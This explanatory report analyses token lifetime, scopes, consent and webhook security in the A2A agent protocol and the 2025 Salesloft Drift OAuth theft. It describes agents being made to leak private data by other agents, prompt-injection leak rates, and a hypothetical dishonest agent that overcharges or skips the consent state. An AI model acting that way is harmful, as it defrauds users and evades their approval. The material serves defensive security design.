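### Seven changes and who would enforce them

| Change | In the holiday booking | Who would have to enforce it |
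|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Five minutes for the payment token | Authorisation server |
| Strong customer authentication | The user confirms with two factors | Bank or payment service |
| Granular scopes | Free dates only, no appointments | Authorisation server and calendar service |
| Explicit consent | The task pauses until the user agrees | Remote agent |
| Direct data transfer | Card details bypass the agents | The user's app and the hotel |
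| Multi-transaction approval | One approval for all three payments | Authorisation server or bank |
| Compliance with payment standards | Payment agents follow the banking rules | Payment service |

Only the consent step would mainly change A2A's own messages. Most of the other changes would require a bank or an authorisation server to do something that A2A already allows.

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is a term from the EU's second payment services directive, PSD2. It requires customers to prove their identity with at least two independent elements from three categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Louck and colleagues define SCA more loosely and count biometric verification as one way to provide it, but a fingerprint alone does not satisfy the directive.

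For online payments, the EU's technical rules also tie the customer's approval to the amount and the payee or, for a batch, to the total and the named payees. Multi-transaction approval would therefore fit the rules if the bank asked once for approval to pay a particular hotel, airline and taxi firm $1,550 in total. The agent would first need to settle on all three companies and their prices.

Consent fatigue is the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing too many. Louck and colleagues compare it to clicking through cookie banners. Booking the holiday takes three approvals if each payment needs its own, and more if a price changes. Two of the seven changes are therefore in tension, because explicit consent adds prompts while multi-transaction approval removes them. One approval for the complete list, with a new prompt only for something outside it, is probably a sensible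 compromise. Louck and colleagues also report that repeated prompts raise errors by up to 50%, but they don't explain what counts as an error, and their source is the May proposal.

For the consent step, the three researchers proposed a task state named `USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED`. The remote agent would move the task into this state before paying or sharing personal data, and the user's app would respond with a proper approval dialogue. The researchers contrasted their state with `INPUT_REQUIRED`, which doesn't let the app easily tell a request to spend $1,000 from a question about window seats, but the existing `auth-required` state is closer to what they proposed. Grith's *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection* lists the absence of `USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED` as one of the protocol's flaws, and version 1.0 still lacks it.

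### What the evidence supports

The threat model is a "semi-trusted" network of agents. In their November comparison, Louck and colleagues explain that some intermediary agents follow the protocol but read whatever they can, and others are malicious. Attackers can intercept traffic, reuse stolen tokens and fake an agent's description of itself, but they cannot get physical access to machines or take full control of a language model. This model suits a holiday booking quite well, because the user knows little about most of the companies involved.

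The experiments mostly test whether agents leak private data, rather than how tokens are handled. In one, the researchers used n8n, a workflow automation tool, to set up an agent that held private information and was told to keep it secret. A second agent, built to extract the information, succeeded without any advanced technique. A revised version of the proposal reports further prompt injection tests, in which the modified protocol leaked substantially less data and added little delay. Louck and colleagues later cited this work for a success rate of 60 to 90% in simulated attacks on A2A and for leakage close to 100% from unprotected agents.

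These figures measure how often a language model reveals data from its own input. A shorter token lifetime cannot change that, and neither can a narrower scope once the data is in the input. The experiments support direct data transfer well, since an agent can't reveal a passport number it never received. The case for five-minute tokens and narrow scopes rests on reasoning and the holiday example. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposed refinements as "largely conceptual and example-driven", which seems fair for the token lifetimes and scopes.

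Much of the other evidence comes from other products. The May proposal cites eight entries from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE), none of them in A2A. They include flaws in Acronis's backup software, Apple's operating systems, the LangChain toolkit for building agents, and GitLab, where some cancelled tokens kept working. These cases show that excessive permissions and tokens that outlive their purpose do occur in real software. But they are programming errors, whereas A2A's designers left token rules out on purpose, so the cases are weak evidence of how A2A deployments behave.

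The researchers were right about the specification's main omission. Version 0.2.1, current when they published, set no token lifetime, and a card could not specify a stronger permission for booking than for searching. It also had little on privacy. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) counted 9,501 words in the specification and found its only advice on data privacy in the last line, which said to obey the applicable rules and "minimize sensitive data transfer".

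The charge of overbroad scopes is harder to support, because A2A defines no scopes of its own. Each company writes its own, so finding out whether they are too broad would require a survey of A2A deployments, and in May 2025 the protocol was only a month old. The closest evidence in the proposal is a 2023 study of ordinary websites by Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen, who found that 18.5% of OAuth deployments asked for unnecessary scopes. Agent developers seem likely to do the same. In the November comparison, Louck and colleagues cite the same study but present the figure as an increase in risk instead of a share of websites, claiming that broad scopes raise the probability of leaks and privilege escalation by about 18.5%.

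### Five minutes with a dishonest booking agent

A dishonest booking agent receives the token legitimately, so it doesn't need to wait for a leak, and requiring proof that it possesses a private key does not stop it. If the token authorizes payments without further restrictions, a program that sends one $1,000 charge per second can take $300,000 in the five minutes before the token expires. A limit of $1,000 per payment would not help, because each charge stays within it.

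A limit on the total works better. If the payment service keeps count and stops at $1,550, the user can lose at most $1,550, whether the token lasts five minutes or a day. If the token also names the payees, the agent can't send the money to itself. The agent could still book a $700 room for $1,000 and split the difference with the hotel. No token rule is likely to catch that, so the user would have to notice that the room was overpriced.

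The consent state does not stop a dishonest agent either, because in A2A the remote agent sets the state of its own task. A dishonest agent can stay in `WORKING` and charge the card instead of moving to `USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED` and waiting. The three researchers expected the state to give regulators verifiable evidence of approval, but a record of task states contains only what the agent reported. The authorisation server or the bank, where the user approved the payment, would provide better evidence, and either could also refuse to release money without that approval.

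Direct data transfer has a similar gap. The card details no longer pass through the booking agent, but the user probably still gets the hotel's payment address from it. A dishonest agent can supply the address of a convincing fake page, and the user will type the card number into it. The user's app needs a way to verify the address without relying on the agent.

### What happens when the user approves too late

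Suppose the authorisation server issues the five-minute token at 10:00, when the agent has found its three offers, but the user is in a meeting until 10:07. When they approve the offers, the token has already been expired for two minutes. Issuing the token only after the approval, as the ordinary OAuth flow does, avoids this problem, but three companies' booking systems then have to finish within five minutes. If the hotel takes the payment at once and the airline's system hangs, the user may end up with a non-refundable room in a city they cannot reach. A taxi that charges at the end of the ride can't use the token at all, because it will have expired by then.

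The assistant could instead request a new five-minute token for each payment. To do this, it needs something that outlasts the first token and shows the authorisation server what the user approved. A refresh token would work, but attackers would then have reason to steal it. It is safer for the authorisation server to store the approval, including the three payees, the amounts and an end date, and to issue a token only for a payment that is still outstanding. Someone who stole the refresh token could then do little more than make the remaining approved payments.

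The price may also change before the user approves, and a longer-lasting token would not solve that. A flight that cost $500 at 10:00 may cost $540 at 10:07. If the user approved exactly $500, the agent has to ask again, which brings back consent fatigue. If they approved "up to $600", a dishonest agent can charge the full $600.

### Whether A2A should set the limits

A reasonable reply to the critique is that the authorisation server sets a token's lifetime and scope, as it always has in OAuth, and A2A does not run one. A weather service and a bank need very different tokens, so a protocol that connects both cannot prescribe the right lifetime for either. A company that wants five-minute tokens can have them without any change to A2A.

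Two guides from security companies fit this view. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* attributes authentication risks to improper implementation and inadequate credential checks. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* predicts that most mistakes will be in the executor, the part of a server where the developer writes what the agent does. A stricter specification would not stop a developer from writing a booking agent that cancels reservations without checking whose they are.

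The reply explains why A2A should not prescribe one lifetime for everyone, but it does not justify having no rule at all. A2A already tells deployers to encrypt their connections, even though deployers run those too. If a token is a JWT with issue and expiry times, the remote agent can calculate its lifetime. The specification could therefore require agents that take payments to publish a maximum lifetime on their cards and refuse any token that exceeds it. Authorisation servers would not need new software, though some would need new settings. The client agent could also read the limit before sending any work, which it cannot do now because, as Grith points out, each implementation decides how authorisation works.

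### The hotel payment as a scope and as a detailed request

The $1,000 limit is difficult to express as a scope. With a plain scope, the client's request to the authorisation server might contain this:

```
scope=payments:create
```

This scope permits payments but doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. A company could define a scope like `payments:hotel:1000usd`, but it would soon need a separate scope for every price.

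OAuth has had a better way since 2023. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396, add a parameter named `authorization_details` that holds a list of JSON objects. Decoded, a request for the hotel payment might look like this:

```
authorization_details=[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://pay.booking.example/"],
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "1000.00" },
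    "creditorName": "Hotel Miradouro",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "PT50..." }
  }
]
```

Only the `type` field is required in every object, and it determines which other fields may appear. `locations` names the service where the client would use the permission, and `actions` lists what the client would do there. The remaining fields are specific to this type of payment. The flight and the taxi would be two more objects in the same list, so the user could approve all three together.

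The process is otherwise close to the OAuth flow in the first section:

1. The assistant sends the list to the authorisation server.
2. The server checks that it knows the type and that the fields are valid. It must reject a request that fails this test, whereas it may simply ignore part of a scope.
3. The user sees "Pay $1,000 to Hotel Miradouro" and approves or refuses.
4. The server issues a token tied to these details and tells the assistant what it granted.
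5. The payment service reads the details, either in the token or by asking the authorisation server, and compares them with the payment that the agent wants to make.

With this token, the dishonest agent cannot pay itself or raise the amount. It could still try to send the same $1,000 payment 300 times, because the standard does not limit a token to one use. To prevent this, the payment service has to record that it has already made the payment. The time limit is separate from the payment details, so a token with precise details can still last a week.

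Permissions this precise work only if the authorisation server, the payment service and the client all support the same type, and there is no universal list of types. The assistant must also know the hotel before it asks for permission, so it can't handle "find me something nice and book it" in a single step. An A2A Agent Card has a place to list scopes but none for these types, so a client would have to look for them in the authorisation server's published settings. Later payment schemes for agents put similar limits into signed mandates or into tokens that work at only one merchant.

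### A broad scope on Google's own interface

A token's scope may be a poor guide to what the token permits, as in Google's own version of the A2A interface. According to Google Cloud's reference documentation, every A2A operation accepts a token with the scope `cloud-platform`, whether the client wants to send a message, read a task or cancel one. That scope covers nearly everything a customer has on Google Cloud, including databases and stored files, so a token used to ask an agent for a weather report could also delete a database if its scope were the only limit.

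Google allows a request only if the token's scope covers it and the account behind the token has permission for the particular resource, which Google's access management system checks separately. A token with the broad scope can therefore reach only one agent if that is all the account may use, but someone who steals an administrator's token can do most of what the administrator can.

This partly answers the complaint about scopes, because a token with a broad scope doesn't necessarily grant broad access. It also makes whoever sets up the account responsible for limiting that access. A developer is fairly well protected if they give each agent its own account with two or three permissions. But if they test the agent with their own administrator login and never replace it, the agent's token has the same problem as the payment token in the holiday example, and it gives access to the company's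 entire cloud.

### Two later comparisons

Two later papers repeat the criticisms of A2A's tokens. One of them, a November comparison of three protocols by Louck and colleagues, is not independent confirmation, because they rated A2A from the literature, mostly their own May proposal, and did not test it. They tested the other two protocols, CORAL (which settles payments between agents on a blockchain) and ACP (the IBM protocol that had merged into A2A that August).

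They ran nine kinds of attack on CORAL's official server in each of 50 trials. In every trial, a client with a valid session number and the wrong secret key could connect and read the session's messages. So could a client with an invented agent name. They also opened 20 sessions and 20 connections in quick succession, and the server never slowed them down. It did reject every altered or replayed message, and it never leaked data from one session to another.

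The ACP tests are less informative. The researchers built their own simulation of an ACP system and deliberately checked only some message signatures, to imitate a careless deployment. Across 50 trials of a holiday booking, some attacks altered messages, replayed them and extracted made-up passport numbers. This shows optional protection fails when developers leave it partly off, which also applies to A2A's optional signatures. The tests don't measure how many real deployments do this.

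Louck and colleagues combined the test results and the literature ratings into one score, counting each confirmed weakness as 1 and each partial one as 0.5. A2A received 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. The formula has no value for weaknesses labelled as only theoretical, and seven of CORAL's fourteen entries in the detailed results have that label. A2A could not receive that label in practice, because every rating from the literature counted as confirmed unless the weakness could not apply.

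Some of A2A's 12 points are doubtful for other reasons. It receives one for having no consent mechanism and another for consent fatigue, because it supposedly asks the user to approve every task and payment. Both can't be true of the same protocol, though they could be true of two different deployments. Louck and colleagues criticise A2A for tokens that are "sometimes valid for hours", yet credit CORAL with a partial defence because its tokens last 24 hours by default. They file the problem under CWE-614, a catalogue entry about cookies that lack a security setting, but the entry for sessions that expire too late is CWE-613. Their example of a thief who picks up a token on public Wi-Fi is also unlikely, because A2A requires encryption in production, and a thief would have a better chance of finding a token in a log file.

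Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compared A2A with MCP and two other protocols in February 2026. In a survey of published work that includes the May proposal, they list overly coarse scopes and missing limits on token lifetime among the known threats to A2A. They then rated each protocol on twelve risks, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two. The ratings are expert judgements based on the specifications because, they explain, there were few public deployments and no incident data. They judged A2A's risk while agents are running to be moderate.

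The paper also assesses A2A's scopes inconsistently. In its list of threats, it describes A2A's tokens as typically too coarse, which lets an attacker expand into other areas. In its ratings, it places A2A above MCP partly because A2A's "scoped tokens" keep the damage local. Each description fits some deployments, and the A2A specification requires neither coarse nor narrow scopes.

The team's only experiment was on MCP. They connected a client to two servers that offered a payment tool with the same name, one legitimate and one malicious, and counted how often the client called the wrong one:

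| How the client chose | Wrong server called, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| First in the list, legitimate server first | 0 |
| First in the list, malicious server first | 100 |
| Best description, legitimate server more convincing | 0 |
| Best description, malicious server more convincing | 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 |

The first four results follow from the selection rules, and the last is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment still shows that a tool's name does not identify its provider, but it has no bearing on how long a token lasts or what the token permits.

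On token lifetime and scope, the three papers amount to a single argument, which one paper made in May 2025 and the other two cite. A researcher could test it independently without much difficulty by setting up several A2A servers with their default settings, obtaining a token for a simple search, and recording which other skills the token opens and how many hours it keeps working.

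## The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer records from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on company websites. Salesloft, which makes sales software, had bought Drift in 2024, and many customers had connected the agent to Salesforce, where they keep their contacts, sales and support cases. The theft did not involve A2A, because Drift called Salesforce's ordinary programming interface with an OAuth token for each customer. But A2A agents often carry the same kind of token, so the theft is still useful evidence of the harm a stolen one can do.

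### How the attackers reached the tokens

According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the intrusion began on 22 March. It also found that the attackers used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied some from environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts).

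In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or AWS. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they manipulated the chatbot. Keeping tokens away from the language model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, would not have helped, because the attackers took the tokens from storage.

A single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, according to the Google analyst Tyler McLellan in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. They then used a Python program to automate the theft from each one. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both could be right, since Salesforce has far more than 700 customers. Google's figure also includes some companies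 that lost nothing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest activity that Mandiant found |
| 8 August | First known theft of data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | Attackers read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known theft from Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 22–28 August | Many of the affected companies learn of the theft |
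| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

### What they took

Cloudflare (2025), a large web infrastructure company, reconstructed the attack on its own Salesforce account. The attackers first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the kinds of record the account held. Over the next two days they took some case data, studied how the support system worked and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 16 August they counted the support cases. The next day they logged in from a new IP address, started a bulk export at 11:11:56 and had the text of the cases by 11:15:18. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare could still piece together what had happened from other logs.

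The export contained customers' contact details and their correspondence with support staff, but no attachments. Curry (2025), in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident*, reported that the security company Zscaler lost similar data, as well as details of its customers' licences. Most of this was ordinary business information, but Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the theft, conclude that the attackers were mainly after credentials. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

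Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because customers paste in logs and keys when something doesn't work. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all between 26 and 29 August and saw no sign of misuse, but the attackers had held them for at least nine days by then. Revoking Drift's token had no effect on these credentials, which each had their own permissions and lifetime.

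### How access was cut off

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and the attacks stopped, according to Google. Revocation probably worked because Salesforce both issued the tokens and received the requests that used them. A remote agent that checks only a token's signature and expiry time would have kept accepting the revoked tokens until they expired.

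The warning to customers was less effective. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. So customers had little reason to search their support cases for exposed passwords. The notice also told customers who did not use the Salesforce connection that they were not affected. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and said it had revoked them. The first known use of those tokens was 19 days earlier.

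Salesloft later replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. It could not cancel API keys this way, so customers who had used them to connect Drift had to cancel each one in the service that had issued it. An A2A Agent Card can also specify API key authentication, and a company that chooses this option can expect the same work after a theft.

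The clean-up also disrupted services beyond Drift. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that the company disconnected all Salesloft products on 28 August as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in its integrations outside Drift.

### Later thefts and the record on A2A

The Drift theft may have led directly to another. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight, which makes customer management software, was a victim of the theft, and that Gainsight's own connection to Salesforce then exposed more than 200 companies that autumn. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed that secrets from the Drift theft had helped it reach another 285 Salesforce accounts, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach*. The group has reason to exaggerate, but its claim is consistent with the search for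 credentials that Google described.

The closest parallel from 2026 is the theft from Klue, which the Salesforce news site Salesforce Ben describes as an AI platform for information about competitors. According to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), attackers got in on 11 June with an old, unused testing credential that still worked, then added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists Slack, Google Drive, Zoom and SharePoint among the services those tokens connected to. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) names five security companies that lost Salesforce data, including Tanium, which had also lost data through Drift.

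*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, November 2026) reported that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models at someone else's expense. Such theft mainly costs the victim money, whereas the Drift tokens gave access to other companies' data.

None of these thefts is a confirmed attack on a live A2A deployment. This is weak evidence that A2A systems are safe, because Anbiaee and colleagues knew of few public deployments in February 2026, and a company that had an OAuth token stolen from one might report the theft without naming A2A.

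### The address check at Okta

Of the common remedies, only restricting connections to approved network addresses visibly stopped the attackers. The identity company Okta, which also used Drift, had set up this restriction in Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because they connected from an unapproved address.

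CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares Okta's case with that of Zscaler, which lost data and later listed IP address limits among its lessons. Comparing two companies can't prove that these limits protected Okta, but the attackers and the type of token were the same in both cases, and Okta's logs recorded the failed attempts.

The attackers do not seem to have tried hard at Okta. Its security chief, David Bradbury, saw only a short burst of attempts and suspected that a single script had hit every target. The attackers had already broken into Drift's cloud environment, so with more patience they might have sent their requests from Drift's own servers and passed the address check. The list of allowed addresses also has to be narrow. One of the addresses used against Cloudflare belonged to AWS, which also hosted Drift, so a rule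 that admitted all of AWS would have let the attackers in.

Bradbury told CyberScoop that setting up such limits can take days or weeks, and many online services do not offer them. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that both vendors had published their address ranges before the attacks, so customers of either could have used them. Address limits would be harder to apply in A2A when a remote agent accepts work from unfamiliar clients, because it cannot list their addresses in advance.

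### Remedies that the theft did not test

Whether the other remedies would have helped has to be inferred from what the attackers did. Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped only if the attackers could not renew them. The main export at Cloudflare took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so a single fresh five-minute token would have been enough to complete it. But the attackers came back over five days. If they had held only a five-minute access token on 12 August, they would have left with little more than a list of record types, unless they had worked faster.

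Public accounts don't specify whether the Drift attackers also had refresh tokens, although Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens. Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data* reports that the attackers at Klue used stolen integration credentials to generate new Salesforce tokens, which let them renew their access.

Ending the permission itself on time would have made a bigger difference for some companies. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July but left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. SpyCloud, another security company, was also a former customer, and its token may still have given access to its data. If both companies had cancelled their tokens when they stopped using Drift, the attackers could not have used them. These cases are the clearest example of the risk of a standing grant, a permission that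 continues until someone cancels it.

Rotating refresh tokens might have exposed the theft early. Drift was still running, so it and the attackers would eventually have tried to use the same token, causing Salesforce to cancel the connection. The same failure at hundreds of customers would have been hard to miss. This assumes that the attackers used refresh tokens and could not keep copying the new ones from Drift's storage. Rotation would also have worked less well for a company like Zscaler if Drift was no longer refreshing its token.

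Replacing credentials on a schedule is a cruder measure. Cloudflare now issues new secrets for its integrations every week. About 109 hours passed between the attackers' first login and the main export, so a weekly change at a random time would have had a 65% chance (109/168 hours) of falling between the two. The attackers could have avoided this by starting the export on the first evening.

Narrower permissions would almost certainly have reduced the damage. A chatbot that passes on enquiries may need to create support cases, but it probably does not need to read old ones. Without that access, the attackers could not have taken Cloudflare's 104 tokens through Drift. Dynatrace lost only business contact information because it did not keep support cases in Salesforce, according to a public list of disclosures, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*. Similarly,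 the Drift Email tokens worked only for mailboxes that someone had specifically connected, so the attackers could not read the rest of a company's email, but the one exposed mailbox at the software company Elastic still contained a few credentials that may have worked.

Bradbury argues that sender-constrained tokens, specifically DPoP, could have prevented the central problem. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but the argument is sound if the attackers copied only the tokens. They also copied other secrets, though, and could have taken Drift's signing keys too if those were stored in the same place. If the keys had been in separate hardware that signs requests but never releases the key, the attackers would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, which would have been slower and probably easier to notice.

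Detection had the most room for improvement, since the attackers were active for more than four months before the first known export. Their traffic was also unusual. Some of it came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some carried the program name `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`. All genuine Drift traffic came from known addresses, so Salesforce or its customers could have flagged the first login from anywhere else. At Cloudflare, that would have left four and a half days to act before the main export. Zscaler got an alert about unauthorised addresses, but not until a week after the thefts had ended.

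SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since added near-real-time detection of suspicious OAuth activity to one of its security products. An alert that arrives after an export has begun may be too late if the export takes three minutes. Klue detected its intrusion within about a day, but the attackers had copied customers' data before the company contained it. To prevent such a fast theft, the service has to block the suspicious request automatically, as Salesforce did using Okta's address list.

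## A task that outlasts its token

At 18:00 an assistant asks another company's reporting agent for a quarterly sales report. The assistant's access token lasts ten minutes, but the report won't be ready until 06:00. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows for long tasks like this, and one of its examples is a sales report that takes seven and a half hours.

A2A does not tie a task to the token used to start it. When the token expires at 18:10, the task stays in the `WORKING` state and the reporting agent keeps working. Whether the assistant notices the expiry depends on how it follows the task.

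### What happens at 18:10

If the assistant polls, its first request after 18:10 fails. The reporting agent must reject the expired token, typically with HTTP error 401, and should indicate what kind of credential it needs. The assistant then gets a new token and asks again. Polling all night takes 72 ten-minute tokens. A token has to be valid only when the assistant sends a request, so the assistant could instead wait and ask once at 06:00, which takes only one new token.

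If the stream is open when the token expires at 18:10, probably nothing happens. The reporting agent checked the token when the assistant opened the connection, and every later update is part of its reply to that one request. The stream can therefore run until 06:00, almost twelve hours after the token expired. If the connection breaks at 23:00, the assistant needs a valid token to open another.

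Once the assistant has registered a webhook address, it no longer needs its current token. At 06:00 the reporting agent sends a notification to that address and authenticates with a secret the assistant supplied. The notification may contain the report. If it only announces that the task is complete, the assistant needs a new token to fetch the result.

Webhooks best suit a task that outlasts its token. Ghumare advises against streaming for any task that may still be running when the developer deploys a new version of the server, because deploying restarts the server and breaks the connection. The server should also store webhook registrations in a database, since a restart can erase any that it keeps only in memory.

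### Three credentials with different jobs

The example involves three credentials, and they fail in different ways:

| Credential | When it has to work | If it stops working at 18:10 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's token for the reporting agent | Whenever the assistant sends a request | The assistant cannot check or cancel the task until it gets a new token |
| The reporting agent's token for the sales database | Whenever the agent reads data, perhaps all night | The work stops |
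| The secret for the assistant's webhook | Whenever the agent sends a notification | The assistant rejects the notification and may miss the result |

A developer can easily extend the wrong token. Suppose the report fails at 18:10 because the agent's database token has expired, and a developer gives the assistant a twelve-hour token. The database still rejects the agent's requests, unless the agent forwards the assistant's token, which it should not do. Someone who steals the assistant's token at a random moment can now use it for an average of six hours instead of five minutes.

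### Four ways to keep reading the data overnight

The reporting agent could hold a refresh token for the sales database and use it to get a new access token every ten minutes. If the user's employer disables their account at 21:00, the authorisation server can refuse the next refresh, and the agent loses access by 21:10. A thief could keep using the refresh token after the report is finished, so the agent should revoke it at 06:00.

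Alternatively, the agent could log in to the database as itself. This fits A2A's general approach, because the protocol treats agents as standard enterprise applications (Red Hat, 2025), which often have their own accounts. The agent can get new tokens at any hour without involving the user. However, its account probably covers the data of everyone it works for, so a mistake or a planted instruction can expose much more than one user's sales figures. Disabling the user's account at 21:00 also doesn't affect the agent's access.

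The agent could also fetch a token only when it needs one. If it reads the database at 18:05, 22:00 and 04:00, it needs three ten-minute tokens, which are valid for 30 of the night's 720 minutes. A thief who copies the agent's memory at a random moment has about a 4% chance of finding a token that works. For this to be safer than a refresh token, the authorisation server has to store the user's approval, as in the holiday example, with an end time such as 07:00. Otherwise the agent needs some other long-lived credential to get its tokens, and the thief will look for that. The report fails if the authorisation server is down at 04:00.

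The assistant can use the same method for its own token. The *Changelog* (2026) of a community-made A2A kit describes a client that responds to a 401 error by calling a function to get new credentials, then retrying the request. The developer writes that function, which should not request scopes just because the server specifies them.

Finally, the agent could pause, move the task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and tell the user what it needs. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that requests approval before it restarts a payment service. A pause is sensible for a rare and risky action like that, but not for renewing a token. If the reporting agent pauses at 02:00 with four hours of work left and the user wakes up and approves at 07:30, the report is ready at 11:30 instead of 06:00.

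Pausing a task does not itself authorize anything, and Ghumare stresses that an agent must not assume a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task. An agent that followed this rule by pausing for every database read would soon cause consent fatigue.

The assistant must also keep monitoring a paused task, because the agent may resume as soon as it has the credential, without waiting for another message. The specification's section on authorisation recommends keeping streams open during the pause, but this conflicts with its rules for plain HTTP, under which streams close. An assistant that relies only on its stream may therefore not learn that work has resumed.

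For the overnight report, fresh tokens backed by a stored approval seem the best choice. A refresh token is a reasonable substitute if the authorisation server cannot store approvals in that much detail.

### The webhook configuration field by field

The assistant can register its webhook in the same request that starts the task:

```
"configuration": {
  "returnImmediately": true,
  "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
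    "url": "https://assistant.example/hooks/sales-report",
    "token": "f3b91c...",
    "authentication": {
      "scheme": "Bearer",
      "credentials": "9d27ae..."
    }
  }
}
```

It can also register one later with a separate request. The configuration has six fields:

- `url` is the address for notifications and the only required field.
- `token` is a string that is unique to the task or session. The specification's format for notifications has no place for it, so developers have to find out how their kit sends it.
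- `authentication` contains an HTTP scheme, such as Bearer or Basic, and the secret that the agent puts in the `Authorization` header of each notification.
- `taskId` names the task. It stays empty in the request above because the task does not exist yet.
- `id` identifies the registration, so that the client can look it up or delete it.
- `tenant` is the same routing label as in SendMessage.

A client can register a webhook without a secret, because only the address is required. The client then cannot tell a real notification from a fake one.

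The secret is also sent in the body of the request, next to the message, although A2A normally keeps credentials in headers, which the language model does not receive. The reporting agent's software therefore has to remove the secret before it passes the request to a model or writes it to a log.

### Four dangers of webhooks

Suppose a thief finds the assistant's ten-minute token at 18:05, five minutes before it expires. If the reporting agent doesn't verify addresses, the thief has enough time to register their own address for the task. A registration lasts until the task is complete or someone deletes it, so the agent keeps sending the thief updates, possibly including the finished report, until 06:00, almost twelve hours after the token expires.

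The assistant may not notice an unfamiliar webhook, since a task can have several and the assistant's own notifications still arrive. It can list the registrations and delete any it does not recognise, but it has to think to check. A narrower scope that excludes registering webhooks may not be available. Google Cloud's broad scopes, for example, also cover it.

A dishonest client can also register a stranger's webhook address for thousands of tasks and let the agent flood it with requests. The specification advises agents to reject internal addresses, but it has no step in which a client proves that it controls a public one. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which searches the specification for gaps with the help of language models, lists the unverified webhook address as one of eleven vulnerabilities. The paper works out attacks for three of the others but not for this one.

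The A2A Project's *Security Guide* for its .NET kit recommends verifying a webhook before activating it. Typically, the agent sends a random value to the webhook's address and activates the webhook only if the receiver returns that value. This protects a stranger whose address has been registered from a flood of notifications, but it does not stop a thief who registers an address they control. The guide also suggests a list of permitted domains for each client, which would stop both attacks.

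A client can register an address that only the reporting agent can reach, such as `http://10.0.0.5/`, and the agent will send a request to it from inside its company's network. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). The damage is usually limited because the agent sends a notification in a fixed format and the attacker does not normally see the reply, but some internal services act on any request they receive.

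Checking the address at registration is not enough, because an attacker can register a domain name that points to a public server at 18:00 and point it to an internal one before 06:00. In *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*, ishymko, a maintainer of the official Python kit, proposes looking up the address immediately before each request, checking it, and then connecting to exactly the address that passed.

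Every agent that receives a webhook secret can use it to send notifications. Suppose the assistant gives the same secret to the reporting agent and to a dishonest weather agent. If the weather agent also knows the report's task identifier, it can announce that the sales report is complete and attach invented figures. The assistant is supposed to check the identifier, although one part of the specification requires this check and another only recommends it. Both the specification and Ghumare recommend a separate secret for each registration, which prevents the forgery.

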